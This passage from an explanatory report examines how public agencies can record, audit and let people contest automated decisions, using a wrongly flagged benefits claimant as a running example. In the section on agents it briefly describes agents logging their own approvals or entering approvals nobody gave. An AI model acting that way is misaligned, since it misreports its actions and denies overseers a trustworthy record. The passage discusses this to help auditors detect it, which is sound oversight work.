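| The record lacks an input or holds a rounded value | Compare the stored inputs with the list the model needs |
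| A programmer changed code outside the model, such as the step that adds up weekly pay | Replay from the original data with the old code |
| The software uses random numbers | Look for the seed, the starting number from which it derived them |
| Somebody altered the record | Compare it with a copy that the same person could not edit |

The pattern of mismatches can also point to their cause. If 300 of the 5,000 flags don't match and all 300 date from after 1 April, the most likely cause is an unrecorded update. If only one doesn't match, someone should check who has edited that record. Differences in the last decimal place matter only if they move a claimant across the threshold.

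The agency should run the test the day after each batch of flags, while it can still find a missing input. To replay old decisions, it must also keep every model version that scored anyone and the surrounding code, or make sure the vendor does.

An examiner can also use a replay to test what caused a flag. For example, they could change the cleaner's payroll income from €900 to €720 and run version 4.2 again. If her score fell from 71 to 40, the extra payday would explain the flag, and other people paid weekly might be flagged for the same reason.

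### Reviewability

The replay would not show why the model compares income over a single month. Somebody made that choice long before the cleaner applied, and the record of her case doesn't contain it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes keeping records of the whole process so that others can review both individual decisions and the process that produced them. The paper calls this reviewability.

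The idea comes from English administrative law. Judges reviewing an official's decision mostly ask whether the official reached it properly, not whether they themselves would have decided the same way. For example, officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. With the right records, a court can check much of this without understanding how a model works internally. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages with twelve steps.

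| Stage | Steps | A record that could help the cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Minutes of the meeting where managers defined a "wrong" claim |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The note in which a developer chose monthly income over a longer period |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Her decision record |
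| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | An earlier audit that found too many flags among people paid weekly, and the agency's response |

Cobbe and colleagues emphasise that records must capture what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. But they advise against storing everything, since too much material can hide the important parts as effectively as secrecy does. They would select information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible, and relevant to whoever has to examine it.

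The paper offers a framework but does not test it on a working system, so it leaves open what the records would cost and how often they would lead to a correction. It is most convincing on what it calls "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible don't think to write down an organisational choice. A list of twelve steps is a plausible remedy for forgetting, but it would do little about an agency that doesn't want its choices recorded.

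### Committing to a rule in advance

All these records are files, and the people who run a system can usually edit them. An agency facing a lawsuit could replace an embarrassing rule with a better one and give the court the replacement. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, describes how to make such a swap detectable, even if the agency has to keep the rule secret from the public. The method uses a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope that nobody can see into or tamper with. The benefits agency would use it as follows.

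1. Before scoring any claims, the agency combines the model file and the threshold with a long random number, called the opening key, and computes a hash of the whole package.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as an official gazette. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the model.
3. As it scores each claim, it makes similar commitments to the inputs and the output.
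4. When the cleaner appeals, the agency gives an examiner the model, the threshold and the opening key. The examiner computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, the agency had fixed this rule before it scored her.
5. The examiner checks her inputs and output against their own commitments, then runs the rule on the inputs. If the result is 71, the same rule produced her score.

The random number stops people from guessing the threshold. If the agency hashed the threshold alone, anyone could find it by hashing every number from 1 to 100 and looking for a match.

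The agency can prove the last step without opening the envelopes. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could convince anyone that the committed rule, applied to the cleaner's committed inputs, gives the committed output, while keeping the rule and her data private. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applied commitments and such proofs to court-ordered surveillance, and found that they ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal judiciary. But proving that a large model produced a particular score can take far more computation than proving that a court followed a procedure. An agency with a trusted examiner can stop at step 5.

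An agency that draws its own random sample of unflagged claims could quietly redraw until the results look good. It can prevent this by committing to the list of claims and then choosing the random seed in public, for instance with dice, so that anyone with access to the list can repeat the draw.

None of this proves that the rule was fair. An agency can commit to a discriminatory rule and prove that it applied the rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues point out that it could also prove some specific properties of the rule, such as that changing an applicant's gender would not change their credit score. But a model can pass that test and still wrongly flag more women, because other data, such as part-time work, often correlates with gender.

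A commitment also doesn't prove that the payroll figure was true or that the reviewer looked at it, and it can't force an agency to disclose the record. If the Dutch government had published a hash of SyRI's risk model, the court in The Hague could have checked that a model it was shown was the original. But the government refused to show the court any model, and a hash would not have changed that.

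### Logging under the AI Act

EU law will require logs, though not a full decision record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help vendors monitor their systems after sale and help deployers monitor their operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and not, for example, for a system that flags benefit claims. Those contents are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it.

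Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for deployers and the logs they control. Data protection law or other legislation can set a different period. The cleaner appealed six months and twelve days after the decision, so an agency that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted hers. That period is hardly appropriate if claimants have longer than six months to appeal. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the agency also needs a contractual right to them.

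These duties and Article 14 on human oversight do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to most uses that involve decisions about people. Systems in use before then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that launched its model in 2026 might therefore have almost four years without a logging duty under the Act.

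The technical detail is meant to come from ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard for AI system logging. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, explains that the draft requires logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The logs would cover times, components, errors and how the system handled them, and, where privacy permits, the users involved. The draft leaves the format open and includes a sample data structure. Judging by this summary, such a log is closer to an engineer's fault log than to the cleaner's record, because the listed contents do not include a reviewer's reasons.

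The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), went to a vote that closed in February 2026. By June it had reached the final-draft stage, and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted that neither was final and explained that the European layer is what lets vendors benefit from a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. In November, the German standards body's web page *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026) still listed the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gives June 2027 as the European publication date, which would leave vendors less than six months before the duties begin.

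Following the standard may not be enough. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of oversight if nobody can tell from it what an entry means or how entries relate. An examiner reading the log line "status changed, user 17", for example, could not tell whether the reviewer had cleared the cleaner, stopped her payment or only opened the file.

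### Language models and agents

The replay test depends on a model giving the same output for the same inputs, which language models often don't do. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so one would expect the same text every time.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why this expectation fails, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives slightly different results depending on which two numbers are added first. A vendor's server usually processes prompts from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost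 equally probable, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, though the fix slows the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) would apply the fix only to requests that need it, such as safety audits. An agency would need it switched on for the original request, because replaying the request with the fix can't recreate text the server produced without it.

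If the vendor doesn't offer this, the agency can store the original text and treat the replay as a statistical test. Suppose the cleaner wrote on her form that she is paid weekly, and the model's summary left this out. An examiner could run the same request 20 times. If the detail is missing from only one summary, the original omission was probably chance, but if it is missing from 18, the system has a fault that may have affected many other claimants.

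An agency that uses a language model over the internet also may not know when the vendor changes it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. The agency could run a simpler check by having the model summarise the same 50 invented claim files every night. If about 48 of the summaries normally include the pay interval and one night only 35 do, something has probably changed, even if the version number is the same.

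The decision record should also contain the full prompt, including the standing instructions that the reviewer never sees, because changing one sentence there can change how the system treats everybody. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. The record needs those passages as they stood on the day of the decision, because the agency may have rewritten its guidance on months with five paydays since then.

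Agents make the record harder to assemble. An agent is software that carries out a series of steps using other programs. At the benefits agency, it might look up the payroll data, ask a second agent to summarise the file, draft a letter and suspend the payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that the audit trail for agents must cover the whole chain of decisions and actions, and reports that regulators are converging on automatic logs that make tampering evident. But *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share the work, no single log captures the complete decision. The obvious precaution is to attach the same case number to every step, including those carried out by other agents.

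Logs written by agents also have a weakness as evidence. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the agent being controlled often records its own approvals, and its actions may leave no other trace. The paper recommends testing the log's coverage against a record that the agent does not write. The agency could compare the agent's log with the payment system's records. If the log lists 1,420 stopped payments and the payment system lists 1,431, somebody needs to explain why 11 are missing from the log. For approvals, a security standard cited in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) calls for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. The agency should take the identity from its staff login system, so that an agent can't enter an approval that nobody gave.

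### Claimants' privacy and staff surveillance

Good records can conflict with *data minimisation*, the GDPR's principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. If the agency copied every input for all 100,000 claimants, it would create a second database of incomes and addresses, which thieves could steal and other authorities might want to search. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge this danger, especially for marginalised or vulnerable people.

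The agency can reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by keeping less detailed records for some claims. It could keep full records for the 5,000 flagged claims and for 1,000 unflagged claims that it checks at random. For the other 94,000, it could store only the claim number, score and version. It would then hold 6,000 full records instead of 100,000, but nobody could replay the scores of most unflagged claimants. This seems acceptable when a flag leads to an investigation, but not when it leads to an offer of help, because then the unflagged people may have lost out.

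Time limits help too. If claimants have a year to appeal and an appeal takes up to six months, the agency could delete full records after 18 months, except in open cases. It should keep a short entry for longer, with the claim number, version and decision, so that it can find everyone harmed if an update is later found to be faulty. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a cryptographic record-keeping system that keeps contents private, prevents back-dating and makes deletions accountable. In a simpler version, the agency would keep the published commitment but destroy the data and the opening key, so nobody could use the commitment to guess what the record had contained.

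Reviewers have their own reason to dislike these records. An examiner can see from the log that reviewer 17 spent seven minutes on the cleaner's claim, but a manager could use the same entry to rank staff by speed. Reviewers who expect this will protect themselves, perhaps by leaving a claim open while they take a break, and the logged times will then mean very little. The AI Act offers them limited help. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers who will be "subject to" a high-risk system at work, but it is not clear that this covers officials whose own use of the system is logged.

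The agency can limit surveillance of reviewers by recording only what an examiner needs to know, which is what documents the reviewer opened, what they decided and why. The examiner does not need a record of every keystroke or break. The record can identify the reviewer by a staff code, with the matching name in a separate file that only an appeals officer or investigator can open. Managers would see results for the office as a whole. An agreement with staff representatives could ban the use of the logs to set individual speed targets. The software could also record every search of the logs, including searches by managers.

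Reviewers would still be identifiable under these measures, and they should be, because an official who stops someone's income has to be answerable for it. But detailed records can also protect reviewers. Reviewer 17's screen showed no payslip, and the agency allowed 18 minutes for a check that takes 30. With both facts on file, managers would find it harder to blame the reviewer alone for the cleaner's lost income.

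## Outside audits and public registers

Even if the benefits agency keeps good records, an outsider could find out why the cleaner lost her payment only with access to those records and a reason to look. Four kinds of outsider commonly examine systems like this one.

| Examination | Who does it | When | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts chosen by the agency | Before launch | Documents, and sometimes the model |
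| State audit | An audit office or inspectorate | Mostly during use | The organisation's files, data and model |
| Required bias audit | An auditor whom the employer or vendor commissions | At fixed intervals | Outcome figures by group |
| Independent testing | Journalists or researchers | When they choose | Whatever they can get, often only outputs |

### What each level of access reveals

Suppose 20,000 of the agency's claimants are paid weekly and the other 80,000 monthly. The model flags 2,400 of the first group and 2,600 of the second. An auditor who sees only these outputs can calculate that the model flags 12% of weekly-paid claimants and about 3% of monthly-paid ones. The model may be treating weekly-paid claimants unfairly, or they may simply make more mistakes on their forms.

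To find out, the auditor needs the agency's data on how the investigations ended. If investigators found wrong claims in 120 of the weekly-paid flags and 480 of the monthly-paid flags, the precision is 5% for weekly-paid claimants and about 18% for monthly-paid claimants. The agency is therefore investigating weekly-paid claimants on much weaker evidence.

An auditor with access to the model can find out why by rerunning a few hundred claims without the fifth payday. The auditor needs permission to submit cases and read the results, but not the source code, though the vendor may have to agree to this access in the contract.

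Someone who can inspect an algorithm's formulas can also find simple mistakes. The Dutch justice inspectorate found such mistakes in algorithms that probation officers use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) reports that one algorithm contained swapped formulas and had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that this led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. Probation officers use the system in some 44,000 cases a year (DutchNews.nl, 2026), and judges rely on the resulting reports for sentencing and early release. An outsider who saw only a few scores would probably have missed the error, because nothing in a score shows that it is wrong.

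Auditors can learn from an organisation's files what people knew and who was responsible. When the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked about the quality of one algorithm for its 2021 investigation, the minister had no information and referred the auditors to the supplier. Testing the model could not have revealed this. But the files alone might not have exposed the swapped formulas, since a manual can describe the correct formula while the software runs a different one.

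Peer reviewers see a system while it can still be changed. Canadian federal departments must obtain a review before launching any system above the lowest impact level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks reviewers to check the department's impact assessment, data and bias tests, and to recommend changes. Before launch, the department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary if it can justify withholding the full text. However, the department chooses the reviewers, who get access to the model only "where possible" and don't have to reproduce its outputs. They also can't observe how officials respond to the system's flags in practice, because it isn't in use yet.

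Journalists and academics choose which systems to investigate but often have the least access to them. Spain's national police used a program called Veripol to detect false crime reports. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports* reports that researchers at the University of Valencia found no official data on it, and that the journalism organisation Civio asked for technical information in 2023 and again in 2024. The researchers still identified a serious flaw from how police stations work. Because officers write up the complaints, Veripol was judging whether someone else was lying by analysing a police officer's words.

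### The Netherlands Court of Audit

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that it could analyse the government algorithms it examined and that they "were not black boxes". It also published a framework for auditing them. According to *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (2021), the framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT controls, and includes ethical questions in all four areas.

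The office then applied the framework to nine algorithms and found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One of the three that passed partly automates decisions on whether people are medically fit to drive, so an algorithm that helps decide about individuals can meet the requirements. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that checks passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the algorithm assessed them correctly. The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which forecasts where and when crime is likely.

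In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433, including trials and abandoned systems. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the full report, gives figures on risk assessment for the 287 systems that were in use or on trial.

| Had the organisation assessed the risks? | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
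| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Organisation did not know | 74 | 26% |

The usual summary of this result, that more than half of the systems had no risk assessment, therefore combines systems known to have none with systems for which this was unknown. Some of the gaps are understandable, because a team in the first weeks of a trial may not yet know what data it will use. But the organisations also had not assessed the risks of a third of the systems they considered high-risk.

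The true position could be worse, because the organisations reported on themselves and the office did not check their answers. They also had a reason to play down the risk, since the AI Act imposes strict duties only on high-risk systems. Three organisations put their fingerprint-matching systems in three different risk classes, although differences in how they use them may explain some of this. For 35% of the 120 systems in use, the organisation did not know whether the system met expectations.

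The office's latest examination covered iTrechter, software the police use to search number-plate camera data for patterns that suggest crime. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026) assesses the software against 48 risks and finds that the police controlled most of the important ones fully or partly. A prosecutor must approve every search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had never carried out the data protection assessment the law requires. More importantly, they did not generally track what happened after a match, so they could not establish how many matches officers followed up or how many of those led to anything.

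The office examines three algorithms a year, according to a government letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to examine the 120 systems in use in 2024.

### New York City's Local Law 144

A city can cover many more systems by making their users pay for the audits. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, enforcement began in July 2023.

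The audit centres on one number:

impact ratio = (a group's selection rate) ÷ (selection rate of the group selected most often)

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and continue to use the tool.

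When a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences in who gets an interview, which is what matters to applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

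Missing data can also change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances eight of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio is 0.71. If all 40 were men, the two groups advanced at almost the same rate. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could break the four-fifths rule once such gaps are taken into account.

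The impact ratio would be an even worse guide at the benefits agency, where the favourable outcome is to avoid investigation. The model leaves 88% of weekly-paid claimants and about 97% of monthly-paid claimants unflagged, which gives a ratio of 0.91. This is well above the four-fifths threshold, even though weekly-paid claimants are nearly four times as likely to face an investigation.

Few employers have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, up to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often relies on automation or AI. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced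 an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit may mean only that the employer decided it did not. *Null Compliance* is named after this ambiguity. The ambiguity also makes the published results hard to trust as a sample. In the 13 reports, 96% of the impact ratios exceeded 0.8, but an employer with a poor ratio has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

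The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, since they often don't know an AI tool has screened them, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100percentbronx (2025). The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's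 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Public registers

A public register lists the systems an authority uses, so that people at least know what to ask about. Its main weakness is that agencies usually decide what to enter. Only 22 of the 433 Dutch systems were in the national Algorithm Register in 2024, though not all of them had to be. A follow-up audit by the comptroller found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools and still has no complete inventory (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to assess the tools and take complaints from the public. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

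Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are for use by government employees.

The 86% of systems that count as internal can still affect the public. The benefits agency's model would also count as internal, because the reviewer uses it and the claimant never sees it. One Canadian entry describes Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods and which draws on 28 banks of personal data. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag or whether they must act on it, and the register does not explain how a traveller can object to a result.

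Das and colleagues found that the register's entries describe technical functions and expected savings in detail but seldom mention staff training, and many do not acknowledge that the system can be wrong. About a quarter do not specify their data. Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications, does not appear under that name. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so officials may be better trained than the register suggests, but the public cannot tell. They also cite a count that found publicly available government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, even though federal rules require departments to publish theirs.

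The UK's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which prescribes the information that government departments must share about the algorithms they have deployed. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, written by the panel's chair in June 2026 (Tennison, 2026), confirms that the standard is mandatory and names effective public transparency as a challenge on which ministers could use advice. The panel can't provide assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly, so it does not verify that their records are complete or true. The update gives no figure for compliance. Calculating the share of deployed tools that have a record would require a reliable list of those tools as well as a count of published records.

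### When an audit changes a system

Critics argue that audits and registers certify procedures without removing the harm. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish between two properties of rules. A rule creates *procedural visibility* if it shows the state which systems it runs and how it reviewed them, and *public contestability* if it lets the people affected find out that AI contributed to a decision, object to the outcome and have mistakes corrected. A government can have a lot of procedural visibility and almost no public contestability. US federal policy moved in that direction in April 2025, when new rules kept the inventories of AI systems and the right of appeal but dropped the duties to notify people and to let them opt out.

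This criticism applies to Local Law 144, since a rejected applicant may read that the impact ratio was 0.84 and still know nothing about their own rejection. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing each decision instead. The auditor replaces details that reveal a candidate's sex, race or age with those of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again and checks whether the decision changes. In a test on public data, reviewing 5% of decisions in this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when decisions were chosen for review by group. This evidence is limited because Barach defines harm as a decision that the same replacement would change, and the data did not come from hiring. Still, it shows that an auditor who can query a model could give individual applicants something to act on.

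The criticism applies less to audits with deeper access. The Dutch probation service suspended the faulty algorithm, OXREC, after the inspectorate's report, according to the OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026). The police were much slower to act on CAS, which the Court of Audit criticised in May 2022, when it also called the police's response particularly worrying. Two years later, the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry still listed it as in use. The police began phasing it out only in December 2025, and the updated entry attributes this to one of the police's own evaluations and does not mention the audit.

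The kind of finding may explain part of the difference. Swapped formulas are clearly an error, and the inspectorate had estimated how many recommendations were wrong as a result. The Court of Audit criticised the police for not checking CAS for bias, and an organisation can answer that criticism with more paperwork while the system keeps running. The register entry does list a human rights impact assessment. An auditor who wants a system to change should therefore try to show wrong results as well as missing steps, and showing wrong results requires the data or the model.

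Publicity can also help where outsiders have no formal power. The investigative outlet Follow the Money found that a Dutch police tool for predicting whether individuals would become violent had consistently given higher scores to people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background until mid-2017. The police later stopped using the tool. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* adds that they had never evaluated whether it worked. Spain's police also halted Veripol. It is unclear how much outside criticism contributed to either decision. These examples are also a biased sample, because ignored audits rarely make the news.

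Switching off a system can have disadvantages, which can make an organisation reluctant to do it. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, the Court of Audit noted that staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. This is another reason to keep the old process working and to agree beforehand on rules for when to switch a system off.

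The benefits agency could commit to suspending flags for any large group for which the model's precision is less than half its precision for everyone else. Weekly-paid claimants would qualify, since precision is 5% for them and 18% for everyone else. Suspending their flags until the agency fixed how it compares income would miss 120 wrong claims and avoid flagging 2,280 people with correct claims, or 19 for each wrong claim missed.

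## Explanation and challenge by the person affected

Suspending the flags on weekly-paid claimants would protect other people from what happened to the cleaner, but it would not restart her payments. Somebody would still have to show that the agency was wrong about her. The agency took almost seven months to settle that question, which a few payslips could answer.

### From the first letter to an answer

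The person affected first has to learn that software was involved. North Carolina's framework directs state agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but Gaikwad and colleagues point out that it creates no enforceable right. A resident whom an agency fails to notify therefore cannot use the framework to enforce the notice requirement. The best place for the notice is the decision letter, because every claimant who loses money gets one, whereas few will look up a public register.

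The person affected needs reasons she can check. "Your income does not match our records" is no use to her. "You declared a monthly income of €720, but the payroll register shows €900 for January" is much better, because someone paid €180 a week might notice that January had five paydays.

She cannot prove the error without the evidence behind the reasons. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes people who get no explanation from people who get one they cannot verify, and argues that research and regulation concentrate on the first problem. The agency should show her the payroll entry itself, with the employer's name and the payment dates, and give her an easy way to send her payslips.

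The challenge must then reach someone who can change the decision. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, designers should consider whether an algorithmic review would produce the same result. At the benefits agency it would, because version 4.2 of the model gives the claimant a score of 71 whenever it receives the same inputs. Reviewer 17 would probably also stop the payment again if shown the same screen. The agency should therefore give the case to a different official, who sees the payslips and can restart the payment without the fraud department's permission.

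In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed responses to a consultation and found that most treated challenging an AI decision much like challenging a human one, with an emphasis on human review. This approach is reasonable, but the official who hears the cleaner's appeal also needs the decision record.

Finally, the cleaner needs an answer before the delay harms her. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends an impartial second look with published timelines. EU data protection law gives an organisation one month to answer a request for personal data, and two more if the request is complex, which is slow for someone living on benefits. If she asked on 16 March, the agency could lawfully answer as late as 16 June, by which time she would have missed 14 payments, or €3,500. Printing both income figures in the first letter would cost almost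 nothing and save her the wait.

### Recourse and contestability

Computer scientists have done far more work on *recourse* than on contestability. Recourse means telling people what to change about themselves to get a different result next time, on the assumption that the decision was right. Contestability means that a person can challenge the decision as wrong and have it reconsidered. For example, a bank offers recourse when it advises a rejected applicant to pay off a credit card. The applicant contests the decision by showing that the card belongs to somebody with the same name.

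Recourse would be poor advice for the cleaner. If she declared €900 a month in future, the model would probably not flag her, but she would be overstating her usual income and might receive less than she is entitled to.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) think researchers neglected contestability partly because nobody had defined it precisely enough. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, they propose two standards for judging a decision, both based on the organisation's own aims.

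A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the organisation cares about:

d\* = y

At the benefits agency, y is 1 if the claim really is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and d\* is the flag the agency would ideally give. Nobody knows y when the model scores a claim, so the agency has to work with probabilities. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what the person's true data justify:

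d = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here p(x) is the true probability that a claim with data x is wrong, and τ is the risk level at which the agency has chosen to act. The actual decision can differ from d because the agency has only the model's estimate of p and its own record of x, and either may be mistaken.

Suppose an agency checks every claim with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If 100 claimants each have a true risk of 7%, the agency follows its rule correctly by flagging them all, but about 93 of the flagged claims will have nothing wrong with them. So a false positive doesn't necessarily mean that the model malfunctioned.

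"Normative" here refers only to whether the agency meets its own aims, not whether those aims are just. A claimant who thinks a 5% risk is too low to justify an investigation has a moral or political complaint, which these definitions don't cover.

### What an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues tested three common ways to explain a model's output, using a set of 1,000 German loans.

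| Method | What it produces | What looked wrong in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A small change to the data that would reverse the decision | The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved 1,382 |
| LIME | A simple formula that imitates the model near one person, with a weight for each factor | Asking for more money counted in the same applicant's favour |
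| Anchors | Conditions under which the decision almost never changes | One combination of account status and a long loan term always led to refusal, even for some applicants whose savings seemed good enough |

The first two results came from a decision tree grown without limit. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A bank should not use such a model, but the argument also applies to better ones.

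The applicant who could have borrowed 1,382 marks has good reason to suspect a fault, but the fault may not have affected the refusal. The paper proves this with invented examples. In one, roughly, each applicant has a true probability of repaying, and the bank should lend only above 50%. Its faulty model doubles the probability of everyone below 50%. An applicant with a true probability of 20% gets a score of 40% and is correctly refused. A very similar applicant with a true probability of 26% gets a score of 52% and a loan. The first applicant can show that the bank treats near-identical people differently, but the bank's mistake was to approve the other loan.

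If a counterfactual conflicts with common sense, this therefore shows at most that the model decides some nearby case wrongly, and the same is true of Anchors. A conflict with a LIME explanation shows even less, because the model may only give a slightly wrong probability for a nearby case, without making any wrong decision. These conclusions also depend on common sense being right, and it often isn't. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be almost identical on paper, but a bank has a good legal reason to lend only to the older one.

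The cleaner would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the model would not have flagged her if the payroll register had shown €720. She would then know which figure to dispute. But someone who had really concealed €180 would get the same explanation, so it can't show which of them is honest.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision by its own standards.

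The first is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the agency trains 20 such models, and 12 flag a particular claimant while eight don't. If the claimant's data are accurate, at least eight of the 20 must be wrong about what those data justify. The estimated minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares:

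min(12/20, 8/20) = 40%

The agency has to choose the 20 models at random and without looking at the claimant's data. Otherwise, it could pick models whose results support its position.

This is the weakest of the three grounds, because the formula doesn't identify which models are wrong. It gives 15% whether three models flag the claimant or 17 do, though a claimant flagged by only three clearly has the better complaint. Still, if a different random number could easily have cleared someone, the agency shouldn't stop their money based on the score.

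Incorrect data are a much stronger ground for a challenge. Suppose the payroll register shows €1,400 for a claimant instead of €700 because of a mix-up with a namesake. With the right figure, the score falls from 74 to 31, well below the threshold of 68. The agency can hardly refuse to withdraw the flag, because refusing would mean arguing that its own model is unreliable. To make this case, the claimant must be able to see the recorded data and run the model with a corrected value, which the paper calls "what-if" access.

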